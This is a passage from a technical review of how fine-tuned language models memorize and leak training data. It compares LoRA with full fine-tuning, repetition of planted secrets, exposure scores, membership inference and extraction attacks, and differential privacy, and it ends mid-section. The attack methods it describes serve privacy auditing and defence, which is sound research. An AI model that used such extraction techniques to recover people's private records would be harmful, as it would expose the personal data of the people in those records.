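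Larger models show the same timing. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on up to 5,000 records for up to 8 epochs. Their data included film reviews, medical questions, news summaries and chatbot instructions. After each epoch, they prompted the model with a prefix of 12, 16 or 20 tokens from a record and counted the record as memorized if the model reproduced the next 20 tokens exactly. Memorization rose fastest in the first few epochs, often well before validation perplexity or the task score was at its best.

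One study compared two ways of training on the same data. Domain adaptation used the plain text, while instruction tuning added a description of the task. Instruction-tuned models memorized the most when the checkpoint was chosen by validation perplexity. Choosing the checkpoint with the best task score reduced memorization but gave somewhat higher perplexity.

*Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that a model's perplexity on test answers rose to 16, a sign of severe overfitting, after 20 epochs of fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00002. Its accuracy stayed above 70%, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have seen little reason to stop training.

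Slack and Al Moubayed use partial copying as a warning signal. They count how many sequences of four to six tokens in the true continuation also appear in the model's output, in any order. Records that the model later reproduced exactly usually had high scores one epoch earlier. They propose stopping training when the average score on the training set passes 20%. Across six models, this reduced the share of memorized records from 18.4% to 8.3%, with task performance 7.8 points below the best result. Training with a penalty on sequences that had become much more probable than under the base model did better, with 5.5% of records memorized and performance 5.0 points below the best result.

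In all 18 combinations of model and task type, the stopping rule cut memorization by 55%, to the nearest percentage point. Separate training runs rarely agree so closely, so other researchers should repeat the test before anyone relies on that figure. The test also used only training records, so some of the text counted as memorized may have been predictable anyway, especially in repetitive medical writing. That would inflate the measured memorization rates, although it is less likely to explain why they rose during training.

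It may be impossible to stop training at a point with no memorization. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) examined models at the epoch where they had best learned a language, using a more random language and a less random one. By measures that compare a string's loss with the loss the model could have achieved without training on it, the model had memorized nearly every string in the more random language. An auditor who used only a fixed threshold on the probability of reproducing a string would have wrongly concluded that the model had memorized no strings in the more random language and almost every string in the less random one.

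### Differences between tasks

An earlier study found that the amount of text a model reproduces depends heavily on its task. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned T5, an older Google model that reads an input and writes an output. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each input, or fewer for short texts, and used a plagiarism detector to compare its output with the rest of the training inputs. The detector counted paraphrases as well as exact copies. These are the shares of prompts that led to a match:

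| Task | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing news | 13.98% | 22.33% |
| Answering patients' questions | 1.60% | 8.27% |
| Classifying film reviews | 0.78% | 0.80% |
| Answering questions from a passage | 0.08% | 0.15% |
| Translation | 0% | 0% |

The base model's figures matter because its pretraining data may have included some of the news. Exact copies of patients' questions were rare, at 0.02%, so most matches were paraphrases or condensed versions. Some of these may reflect common medical language rather than one patient's record.

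Longer training increased the match rate only in some tasks. For patients' questions, the rate was 1.60% after one epoch, the same as for the base model, then rose to 3.30% after three, 6.22% after five and 8.27% after ten. For film reviews, it stayed at about 0.8% throughout.

To rule out differences in the data, Zeng and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on one set of clothing reviews, one to summarize the reviews and the other to classify them as positive or negative. The summarization model reproduced more of the reviews. The researchers argue that a summary requires information from the whole text, while a classification may need only a few words.

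Part of the difference may arise simply because T5 learns to produce the output. A classifier therefore gets direct training only on the word "positive" or "negative", while a summarizer trains on sentences that repeat much of the input. The clothing-review experiment can't distinguish this explanation from Zeng and colleagues' explanation, because both predict the same result.

An attacker can infer which examples a classifier was trained on even when the classifier reproduces almost none of them, as the LoRA-Leak attacks on news classifiers showed. A membership test is therefore still needed when extraction rates are low.

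### Model size and the limits of small runs

Zeng and colleagues found that larger T5 models, up to 3 billion parameters, reproduced more text in summarization and medical dialogue but not in classification or question answering. Slack and Al Moubayed found that the share of records reproduced by Pythia models rose with model size, from 12.2% at 2.8 billion parameters to 16.0% at 6.9 billion and 21.8% at 12 billion. For Llama 3 70B, the share was 25.7%.

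Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that model size had an inconsistent effect at the best-validation checkpoint, depending partly on the amount of data. With 20 clinical cases, the normalized AUC rose from about 0.3 in the smallest model to 0.8 in models with 410 million parameters or more. With 2,000 cases, it stayed low in models with up to 410 million parameters and rose only in the two largest. In the task with portal numbers, three model sizes all scored about 0.25.

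When all three model sizes used the same learning rate on the essays, the model with 1 billion parameters memorized the most and the middle size usually memorized the least. When the largest model used a rate of 0.00001 and the other two used 0.0001, the largest memorized less than the smallest. The equal-rate comparison estimates the effect of size alone. The second comparison is closer to practice, because developers often lower the rate for larger models.

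This is a general problem with changing one factor at a time. A new learning rate or dataset also changes when validation loss reaches its lowest point, and the best settings for a small model may be poor ones for a large model. To predict leakage for a new combination of settings, researchers would have to vary several factors together, at the model sizes organisations use. Extrapolating across model sizes is risky. In the rare-secret experiment, the effect was strong at 70 million and 160 million parameters but absent at 1 billion and 8 billion.

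Small test sets add further uncertainty. On the smallest set of essays, with 13 sensitive details, a model that had memorized nothing could have a normalized AUC of up to about 0.36 by chance. With only 20 clinical cases as members, the limit was about 0.26. The large increase with model size on the clinical cases is well outside that range, but a dip at 160 million parameters is not. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also trained each size only once in those runs, so the dip may be noise.

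## Matched comparisons: full fine-tuning against LoRA and other adapters

In most direct comparisons, LoRA leaks less than full fine-tuning. How much less depends on the model, the attack and how well each method has learned the task. The most useful evidence comes from training the same model on the same records with both methods.

### Membership inference on matched models

Ilić and colleagues trained three pairs of models on 10,000 news texts from XSum, using full fine-tuning for one model in each pair and LoRA for the other, and attacked them with EZ-MIA. Both methods used a learning rate of 0.0001, batches of 16 and up to three epochs, and the researchers kept the checkpoint that performed best on validation data. The LoRA runs had rank 16.

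| Model | Training | AUC | Members found at 1% FPR | Members found at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Full | 0.993 | 82.6% | 33.1% |
| GPT-2 | LoRA | 0.553 | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | Full | 0.998 | 98.6% | 96.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | LoRA | 0.835 | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | Full | 0.999 | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Llama-2 | LoRA | 0.840 | 17.6% | 4.3% |

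At a 1% false-positive rate, LoRA cut detection by a factor of 55 on GPT-2, to little more than the 1% that random guessing would achieve. The factor was 13 on GPT-2 XL and 6 on Llama-2, so LoRA gave less protection in the larger models.

In Ilić and colleagues' experiments, detection under full fine-tuning at a 0.1% FPR rose from 33.1% on GPT-2 to 98.1% on Llama-2. They conclude that the training method matters more than model size because all three fully fine-tuned models had an AUC of at least 0.993, but AUCs that close to 1 leave little room for a difference between sizes to show.

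Models trained with the same LoRA recipe can also leak far more on other text. On abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research, EZ-MIA found 46.4% of members against a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, but only 6.5% against Qwen3 14B. Against DistilGPT2, a small, fully fine-tuned model, it found 22.0%. You can't tell from the training method alone which of two different models leaks more.

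### Why LoRA data seemed safe

Ran and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Wen and colleagues that data used for LoRA fine-tuning was not vulnerable to membership inference. Wen and colleagues had tried only one attack, a comparison of losses, but their finding seemed plausible because LoRA trains so few parameters.

Ran and colleagues' results show how much the choice of attack matters. On the medical exam questions, the calibrated loss had an AUC of 0.609 against Llama-2, while calibrated Min-K%++ reached 0.775. Someone who had run only the loss comparison could reasonably have concluded that the leakage was minor.

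The choice of metric matters too. EZ-MIA had a similar AUC against Llama-2 on Wikipedia text but found only 9.4% of members at a 1% FPR. Ran and colleagues also did not test full fine-tuning, so their result shows that LoRA leaks, but it could still leak much less than full fine-tuning.

### Extraction from models trained with LoRA

In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) compared how much training text models reproduce after fine-tuning with each method. They fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2 on scientific papers for 10 epochs, again using the same learning rate for both methods. They then generated 1,000 texts from each model with an empty prompt and ran the plagiarism detector that Zeng and colleagues had used on them.

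They also varied how often each paper appeared, from once to 20 times, while keeping the total amount of data the same. With 20 copies and 10 epochs, a model is trained on each paper 200 times. At that level, more than half of the texts generated by the smallest GPT-2 under full fine-tuning paraphrased a training paper. Copying also increased with model size under full fine-tuning, but under LoRA it stayed close to zero at every model size and duplication level.

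Because the detector found almost nothing under LoRA, Wang and Li also measured how similar in meaning each generated text was to its closest training text. With LoRA, most scores were below 0.6, and very few passed 0.8, their threshold for a close match. The same was true for Llama 3.1 8B on doctors' answers, where fewer than five generated texts passed the threshold.

This measure partly reflects shared subject matter and style rather than memorization. When Wang and Li fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B with LoRA, the median similarity to the training data was lower than for the base model, which had not been trained on that data. A comparison with held-out records would be needed to separate memorization from these other effects.

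It is also unclear whether the LoRA models learned as much as the fully fine-tuned ones. On the scientific papers, full fine-tuning had the best scores for overlap with the reference text. On the doctors' answers, the main overlap score was 0.081 before fine-tuning and between 0.080 and 0.084 afterwards for every method, which is too small a change to show that the methods performed equally well.

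### Comparing models that perform equally well

A model that has learned nothing from the private records cannot leak them. If LoRA leaks less only because it has learned less, a developer could get the same protection by stopping full fine-tuning earlier. A fair comparison therefore requires saving checkpoints throughout both kinds of training and comparing leakage between checkpoints with equal task performance.

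Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on Llama 3.2 3B. They mainly studied federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their records. Each organisation trains a copy on its own data, and the copies are then averaged. The researchers also ran ordinary training on the combined data, and LoRA reduced memorization in both settings.

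The researchers mixed hospital records into a large set of medical questions and repeated 30% of the records ten times. After training, they prompted the model with the 10 to 500 tokens that came before a passage and compared the next 50 tokens it generated with the real ones. They counted close matches as well as exact copies. They measured accuracy as the average over five medical question sets.

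Throughout ordinary training, the LoRA model memorized less than the fully fine-tuned one at similar accuracy. The paper also contains several LoRA runs of the same model that served as baselines for other experiments. Putting them together gives a sense of how much the result can vary:

| Training | Accuracy | Passages reproduced, one copy | Passages reproduced, ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.538 | 4.2% | 62% |
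| LoRA, rank 16, from a comparison of ranks | 0.512 | 1.7% | 6% |
| LoRA, from a test of a modified loss | 0.550 | 2.5% | 29% |
| LoRA, from a test of added noise | 0.562 | 2.8% | 42% |

For records with ten copies, full fine-tuning leaks 1.5 to 10 times as much as LoRA, depending on the LoRA run. The tenfold difference comes from the least accurate of the three LoRA runs, and leakage rises with accuracy across them. These accuracy differences are small and may partly be chance. The other two LoRA runs were at least as accurate as full fine-tuning and still leaked clearly less, so weaker task performance does not explain all of LoRA's advantage.

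The accuracy test measures how well a model answers medical questions, while the leakage test measures how much it memorized from hospital records. LoRA could therefore match full fine-tuning on the questions and still have learned less from the records. Measuring the loss on unseen hospital records would directly test whether it had learned less.

Two other studies also took performance into account. *SOFT* (2025) trained Pythia 6.9B with both methods until they performed equally well, which took LoRA five epochs. LoRA still gave better protection overall, although some of the stronger attacks continued to work. Chen and colleagues, who developed the SAMA attack on diffusion language models, found a less favourable trade-off with LLaDA 8B. Full fine-tuning gave a perplexity of 12.04 and an attack AUC of 0.850. LoRA at rank 1,024 lowered the AUC to 0.638 but raised perplexity to 12.61. At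 rank 256, the AUC was close to chance, at 0.528, and perplexity was 13.27. Without earlier checkpoints from the full fine-tuning run, we cannot tell how much of this protection early stopping would also have given.

### Duplication and model size under LoRA

Bossy and colleagues disagree with Wang and Li about the effect of duplication. In the LoRA run with an accuracy of 0.550, ten copies of a record raised the share of reproduced passages from 2.5% to 29%, a factor of 12. This was nearly as large as the effect under full fine-tuning, where the factor was 15.

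They suggest that GPT-2 may be too small to show memorization under LoRA. The difference in prompts is another likely reason. Wang and Li let the models generate freely, while Bossy and colleagues supplied the true preceding text, which makes a particular record much easier to extract. Wang and Li also found very little with free generation in Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that the prompts contributed, although they did not repeat the training records in that test.

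Bossy and colleagues also found that LoRA protected a larger model less. They compared Llama 3.2 3B with Llama 3.1 70B on law, finance and medical records without duplicates. LoRA reduced the smaller model's memorization by factors of about 4.8, 4.6 and 3, and the larger model's by factors of 3.2, 1.1 and 1.7. They think the default settings suited the 70B model poorly, so its finance result may be unusual. They give no accuracy for these runs, so some of the differences may come from how well each model learned the task.

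When Ran and colleagues adjusted the rank to train about the same number of parameters in every model, leakage rose with model size up to about 1 billion parameters and then fell. By contrast, Ilić and colleagues kept the rank fixed, which gives larger models more trainable parameters. This may partly explain why their larger LoRA models leaked more.

### Earlier results on heads and adapters

Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues (2022) compared ways of fine-tuning GPT-2 before LoRA became the usual choice. In *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods*, they trained the whole model, only its head (the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores for the next token), or only adapters (small layers added between the frozen ones). These adapters are older than LoRA and have a different structure.

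They trained each version for 20 epochs at three learning rates, which gave 60 checkpoints per method. Their attack calibrated the loss with the base model and used a threshold that allowed a 10% FPR. These are the results on Wikipedia text for checkpoints with similar perplexity:

| Part trained | Trainable parameters | Validation perplexity | Members found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 124.4 million | 23.05 | 19.2% |
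| Head only | 38.6 million | 23.93 | 81.6% |
| One of the 12 transformer blocks | 7.1 million | 23.35 to 24.39 | 20.8% to 22.6% |
| Larger adapters | 7.1 million | 23.62 | 16.8% |
| Smaller adapters | 0.9 million | 21.75 | 15.2% |

Guessing would find 10% of members, so the head-only model leaked far more than the others. Adapters had a small advantage over full fine-tuning.

Later work supports the advantage of small added modules but complicates the earlier result for head-only training. Wang and Li found almost no copying after training only the head. They argue that the older membership test misses much of what a model memorizes. That might explain why the test gave a low result for full fine-tuning, but not why it gave a very high one for head-only training.

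The two studies also differ in what they trained and what they measured. Wang and Li's "head-only" version trained the last two transformer blocks as well as the head, and they tested extraction through free generation, not membership inference. Membership inference can succeed where extraction fails, so their newer result doesn't show that head-only training is safe from membership inference.

### The number of trainable parameters

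LoRA may leak less than full fine-tuning partly because it has fewer trainable parameters in which to store records. Bossy and colleagues' finding that higher LoRA ranks led to more memorization supports this, but the number of parameters alone cannot explain the differences between methods. In the GPT-2 comparison, fine-tuning only the head trained less than a third as many parameters as fine-tuning the whole model but leaked about four times as much. Fine-tuning a single transformer block trained about as many parameters as the larger adapters but leaked slightly more.

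Mireshghallah and colleagues also planted a six-digit number 50 times in a set of Enron emails, then checked how highly each model ranked it among the million possible numbers. Their average scores correspond to a rank of about 374,000 after full fine-tuning, 562,000 with the smaller adapters and 42 with the larger ones. The larger adapters ranked the number far higher than full fine-tuning did, although they trained only 6% as many parameters and reached almost the same perplexity.

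Ran and colleagues tested two methods on Llama-2 that train even fewer parameters than LoRA. Prompt tuning, which trains a short sequence of artificial tokens, had 82,000 trainable parameters and an AUC of 0.546. IA3, which rescales some of the model's internal signals, had 1.5 million and an AUC of 0.551. LoRA had 10 million and an AUC of 0.765. Ran and colleagues suggest that prompt tuning and IA3 leak less because they train so few parameters, but IA3 trained 18 times as many as prompt tuning and leaked about the same amount. The researchers do not report how well either method learned the task, so weaker learning could also explain the low AUCs.

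### Learning rates that are equal only in name

A shared learning rate does not mean that LoRA and full fine-tuning change the model at the same speed. LoRA multiplies its added matrices by a constant, so the change to the original weight matrix is

$$\Delta W=\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

In Ilić and colleagues' runs, $r$ was 16 and $\alpha$ was 32, so the constant $\alpha/r$ was 2. They used the AdamW optimizer, whose first step changes each trainable number by about the learning rate, $\eta$. In full fine-tuning, that step therefore changes each weight by about $\eta$.

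With LoRA, $B$ starts at zero, so $A$ gets no gradient at first and only $B$ moves. If the entries of $A$ have a typical size $a$ and random signs, each entry of the weight matrix changes by roughly

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}\,\eta\,a\sqrt{r}$$

For a matrix with 4,096 inputs, a common way of initializing $A$ gives $a\approx0.009$. The change is then about $2\times0.009\times4\,\eta=0.07\,\eta$, or 7% of the change under full fine-tuning. The difference shrinks as $B$ grows, so the final amount of leakage can't be predicted from this calculation. But at an equal learning rate, LoRA can make a much smaller update than full fine-tuning, and higher rates led to more memorization in the controlled runs described earlier.

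Bossy and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the learning rate separately for each method. For ordinary training, they searched rates up to 0.0005 for full fine-tuning and 0.001 for LoRA, and picked the rate with the lowest validation loss for each. LoRA still memorized less, so the learning rate is unlikely to explain the whole difference. It may explain part of the very large gaps that Ilić and colleagues found.

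The remaining difference may come from LoRA's restriction to low-rank updates. Bossy and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns the main patterns shared by the records and leaves out smaller variations that full fine-tuning can use to memorize individual records. They also cite a theoretical argument that LoRA behaves roughly like training with noisy gradients, with more noise at lower ranks. They present both as possible explanations that still need testing.

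### Which layers leak most

The position of the LoRA matrices also affects leakage. Each transformer block has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward part widens the token's internal representation with an up-projection, then narrows it with a down-projection. Llama-2 also has a gate, a matrix that controls how much of the widened representation passes through.

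Ran and colleagues added LoRA to different groups of layers and adjusted the rank to keep the number of trainable parameters about the same. These are the AUCs of the best calibrated attack on AG News:

| Layers trained with LoRA | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.603 | 0.721 | 0.765 |
| Up-projection only | 0.626 | 0.728 | 0.692 |
| Gate only | no gate | no gate | 0.706 |
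| Down-projection only | 0.559 | 0.584 | 0.585 |
| Attention inputs only | 0.573 | 0.609 | 0.597 |

In GPT-2 and Pythia, training only the up-projection leaked at least as much as training every layer. In Llama-2, training only the gate leaked about as much as training only the up-projection. The differences for GPT-2 are small enough that they could be partly due to chance, but those for the other two models are much larger.

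When Ran and colleagues trained only the down-projection, the validation loss was higher than when they trained all layers, by 0.049 for GPT-2, 0.018 for Pythia and 0.012 for Llama-2. Some of the lower leakage may therefore come from learning less. They do not give the validation loss for the up-projection alone, so the two layers can't be compared at equal performance.

*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a related comparison that did not use LoRA. The researchers trained only the feed-forward layers, only the attention layers, or all the weights of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. When a chosen passage appeared once in every 10,000 examples, the model trained only in its feed-forward layers memorized an average of 40 tokens, about 80% as many as the fully trained model. They concluded that memorizing text word for word requires changes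 to the feed-forward layers.

Those feed-forward layers held twice as many weights as the attention layers, which could account for part of the result. Ran and colleagues largely removed that difference in their comparison and still found more leakage from the up-projection than from attention. But the down-projection, also a feed-forward layer, leaked the least in all three models.

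## Planted secrets: how much repetition makes a secret recoverable

The effect of repetition on leakage is hard to isolate in real data. A phone number that appears in twenty emails usually differs in other ways from one that appears once. It may, for instance, be part of a standard signature. Researchers avoid this problem by planting canaries and choosing how many copies of each to include.

### The exposure score

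Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, proposed canaries as a test for language models, along with a score called exposure. They plant a sentence such as "The random number is" followed by nine random digits. After training, they rank all possible numbers by the probability the model gives them. If there are $|R|$ possible secrets, then

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2|R|-\log_2(\text{rank of the true secret})$$

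A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, which gives these scores:

| Rank of the true code | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.0 |
| 625 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 13.3 |

A code that was never in the training data has a median exposure of 1. Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. The maximum exposure depends on the number of possible secrets, so scores for secrets in different formats are not comparable.

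A secret can have the highest possible exposure and still not appear in the model's output. In one test by Carlini and colleagues, the planted number 281265017 was the most probable of a billion candidates. It was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed by one digit. But the most probable first digit was 0, so greedy decoding from the opening words would have missed the number. A search that used the model's probabilities to try the most likely partial numbers first could recover such a number in about 100,000 queries.

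The number of copies needed also depends heavily on the dataset. A small model trained for many passes over 5 megabytes of financial news completely memorized a nine-digit number that appeared in the text only once. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails, was trained on about a billion sequences, and a random phrase inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, far too low to extract it.

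### Email addresses and phone numbers with 1 to 50 copies

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data. They took passages from AI4Privacy, a dataset of texts containing personal details, cut each one off just before the address or number, and trained the model to supply it. Of these secrets, 200 appeared once in the data, 150 twice, 150 five times, 120 ten times, 100 twenty times and 80 fifty times.

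This made 8,450 training examples, which they mixed with 75,000 ordinary ones. The tasks in the ordinary examples were classifying news, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and listing the personal details in a passage. They kept another 1,000 passages out of training for comparison.

The experiments fine-tuned four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters: Llama 3.2 1B and three from Google's Gemma family. One of the Gemma models, VaultGemma, was pretrained with differential privacy. All runs used LoRA at rank 16 with a learning rate of 0.00001 for three epochs, so a model could train on a secret 30 times if the data contained ten copies of it. Every experiment was repeated with three random seeds, and checkpoints were chosen by task performance, without looking at leakage.

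Noor and colleagues used a prefix attack with greedy decoding and counted an extraction if the exact address or number appeared anywhere in the output. These are the average shares of secrets extracted:

| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 0.2% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.8% | 9.1% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
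| Gemma 3 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |

Extraction rises steeply with repetition, but even a secret that appears only once can be extracted. With one copy of each secret, Gemma 2 reproduced one or two of the 200 in an average run. Sampling ten outputs at random for each secret gave similar results. For example, this method recovered 60.8% of the secrets from Llama at ten copies.

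Each column covers different secrets, so the secrets with more copies might also have been easier to learn. To check this, Noor and colleagues trained Gemma 2 on the same 50 secrets at several repetition levels. The model reproduced none of them with one copy, 36% with five, 90% with ten, 95% with twenty and 98% with fifty. Repetition therefore caused most of the increase, at least in this model.

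The differences between models are less certain, because all four used the same training settings. In a second set of runs, Noor and colleagues chose the settings for each model separately, again by task performance. These are the extraction rates at ten copies:

| Model | Shared settings | Settings chosen for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 88.1% | 94.4% |
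| Gemma 3 1B | 1.1% | 93.6% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 0% | 95.8% |

Gemma 3 and VaultGemma had looked resistant under the shared settings, but they leaked as much as Gemma 2 when each was trained with its own settings. Both also became better at the sentence task, which suggests that the shared settings had trained them too weakly. Gemma 3 reproduced 29.8% of the secrets planted only once, although this rate varied widely between seeds. A number of copies that is safe in one training run may therefore not be safe in another, even for the same model. VaultGemma's result shows that private pretraining does not protect data added during fine-tuning.

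### Why the number of copies is not enough

Other secrets in the dataset can affect how strongly a model memorizes a given one. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to classify bank customers' questions, and planted four-digit codes in the training data. When every code had four copies, the median exposure was 3.36. When the number of copies varied between codes, those with four copies had a median exposure of 13.29, the maximum possible.

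Schwarzschild and colleagues then ran a more tightly controlled test on a model that reads screenshots. They kept a group of codes and their positions in training fixed, and added other codes with 8 and 16 copies. The median exposure of codes that appeared only once rose from 4.11 to 6.99. They do not establish the cause. The heavily repeated codes may teach the model how to recall a code from its context in general, which would help it recall the rarer codes too.

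In the Noor experiment, secrets with 50 copies made up nearly half of the planted examples, so the extraction rates at two or five copies may be higher than they would be in a dataset without such heavy repetition. In the check with the same 50 secrets, the rate at five copies was 36%, compared with 46.9% in the main experiment. The lower rate fits this explanation if each run in the check used only one repetition level, but with so few secrets, the difference could also be chance.

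Exposure also depends on when the copies appear in training. With eight copies and a constant learning rate, codes that appeared in the first fifth of training had a median exposure of 3.68, while those in the last fifth reached the maximum. When the learning rate shrank towards zero during training, the early codes had the higher median, 8.76 compared with 1.32 for the late ones. A copy seems to raise exposure more when the model has less time to forget it and when the learning rate is high.

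The largest effect came from whether the model could copy the code from its input during training. When the customer's question contained the code, the median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 copies. When Schwarzschild and colleagues blanked the code out of the question, so that the model had to recall it, the median reached the maximum by 16 copies. They hid the code during testing in both cases.

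The gradient argument explains this well. A model that can copy a code already gives the correct digits a high probability, so training does little to link them to the customer's name. The secrets in the Noor experiment were absent from the input, the condition that produces strong memorization, so their extraction rates are a poor estimate of the rates for a model that learns to copy details from a document in its prompt.

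### Clipping and differential privacy

Noor and colleagues tested the two steps of DP-SGD separately, by training one version of each model with gradient clipping alone and another with clipping and noise. A secret that the model predicts badly tends to have a large gradient, so clipping should slow its memorization. These are the extraction rates without clipping and, after the arrow, with it:

| Model | 10 copies | 20 copies | 50 copies |
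|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64.4% → 2.2% | 94.7% → 38.7% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 88.1% → 40.8% | 94.0% → 93.0% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.1% → 0.3% | 7.7% → 5.7% | 61.7% → 83.3% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 0% → 0% | 6.3% → 0.3% | 45.8% → 45.0% |

Clipping delayed extraction in Llama and, to a lesser extent, in Gemma 2, but gave no protection at 50 copies. In Gemma 3, clipping increased extraction at 50 copies. It also raised Gemma 3's accuracy on the sentence task from 74.6% to 78.3%, so the clipped model may have learned more from its training data, including the secrets.

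With noise added for a privacy budget of $\varepsilon=5$, the attack extracted nothing in 9,600 attempts across all models, seeds and repetition levels. Drawing ten random samples per secret also recovered nothing. But the noise made the models much less accurate. On the sentence task, accuracy fell from 80.7% with clipping alone to 47.4% for Llama, and from 86.3% to 73.8% for Gemma 2. VaultGemma fell to 32.4%, no better than guessing among the three possible answers, so the failure to extract secrets from it is weak evidence that the defence works.

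The runs with separately chosen settings give better evidence. At $\varepsilon=5$, Gemma 2 was 79.2% accurate on the same task, against 87.2% without differential privacy, and it was nearly as good as the ordinary model at finding personal details. The attack still extracted no secrets with 1, 10 or 50 copies. Results at $\varepsilon=3$ and $\varepsilon=8$ were almost the same, so these tests do not help a developer choose between them.

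### Whether membership scores predict extraction

Noor and colleagues tested whether an auditor could use membership scores to find the secrets most at risk of extraction, using only the planted secrets. The AUC here is the chance that an extracted secret had a higher score than one that was not extracted. Across all models trained without noise, it was 0.691 for the loss and 0.544 for WBC, the attack that counts votes from short passages.

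In the runs with shared settings, which produced the 0.544 for extraction, WBC's AUC for telling members from non-members was 0.51 to 0.74. Its membership AUC was above 0.96 for three of the four models in the separately configured runs without privacy, but comparing those results with the 0.544 exaggerates the difference between detection and extraction. Even with shared settings, the two tasks differed for some models. For Gemma 2 without clipping, WBC had an AUC of 0.738 for membership and 0.468 for extraction, while for VaultGemma with clipping it predicted extraction better than membership.

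Noor and colleagues also tested an exposure score, which had an AUC of 0.689. The original exposure score ranks the true secret against other values in the same sentence, but their version ranks each secret's loss against the losses of the 1,000 held-out passages. Their version therefore puts the secrets in almost the same order as the loss does, and unsurprisingly the two scores performed equally well.

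The number of copies was a much better predictor. The extraction rates without clipping imply that ranking secrets by number of copies alone would give an AUC between 0.94 and 0.97 for each model. This is partly because the experiment varied the number of copies by a factor of 50 and kept the secrets otherwise similar. In real hospital data, frequency predicts leakage poorly. Still, an organisation that can count repeated details in its own data has no reason to rely on a membership score alone.

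### Why detection and extraction are different risks

Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, explain the difference with two probabilities. Let $p_0$ be the probability of producing a text without access to the private training data, and $p_1$ the probability that the fine-tuned model produces it. Membership inference depends on how much $p_1$ exceeds $p_0$, while extraction depends on $p_1$ alone. Three invented cases show how the two can come apart:

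| Text | $p_0$ | $p_1$ | Increase | Average attempts to extract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A standard clinical phrase | 0.6 | 0.66 | 1.1 times | 1.5 |
| A phone number in one note | 0.0000001 | 0.00001 | 100 times | 100,000 |
| A phone number in 30 notes | 0.0000001 | 0.5 | 5 million times | 2 |

Only the repeated phone number is exposed to both extraction and membership inference. The standard phrase is easy to extract but gives almost no evidence of membership, while the phone number that appears in one note can easily be detected but is hard to extract.

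This also explains why some membership scores predict extraction better than others. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Enron emails and compared four scores with each email's extraction probability. The plain loss and Min-K% tracked that probability more closely than scores calibrated for how predictable a text is. Calibration removes $p_0$, which helps detect members but discards information about how easily the model generates the text. WBC compares the target model with the base model, so its weak result in the Noor experiment fits this pattern.

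Differential privacy limits $p_1$ only in relation to $p_0$. Liu and colleagues use the bound

$$p_1\le\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}-1+1/p_0}+\delta$$

With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0$, a secret with a $p_0$ of one in a million can rise to at most 2.7 in a million. A text with a $p_0$ of 0.3 can rise to 0.54. The same guarantee limits an attacker's membership advantage to 0.46, so it allows a higher chance of extraction than of successful detection by this measure. In general, this happens when

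$$p_0>\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{3e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

The right side is 0.24 for $\varepsilon=1$ and never reaches one third. For texts that are harder to guess than this, the limit on extraction is stricter than the limit on membership inference, so a model can resist extraction while still revealing membership. This argument compares only the upper limits that the guarantee permits, so it doesn't predict what a trained model will do.

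Liu and colleagues therefore propose measuring extraction directly. A model is $(l,b)$-inextractable if an attacker needs at least $2^b$ queries on average to obtain any protected sequence of $l$ tokens, which is about a million queries when $b=20$. To estimate the worst case, they assume the attacker can choose the sampling settings. A token ranked third then has at most a one-in-three chance of appearing, because the two tokens above it are always at least as probable. A four-token secret with ranks 1, 1, 2 and 3 therefore has at most a one-in-six chance per attempt, and its tokens would have to rank much lower to meet the million-query threshold.

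### When a privacy guarantee prevents extraction

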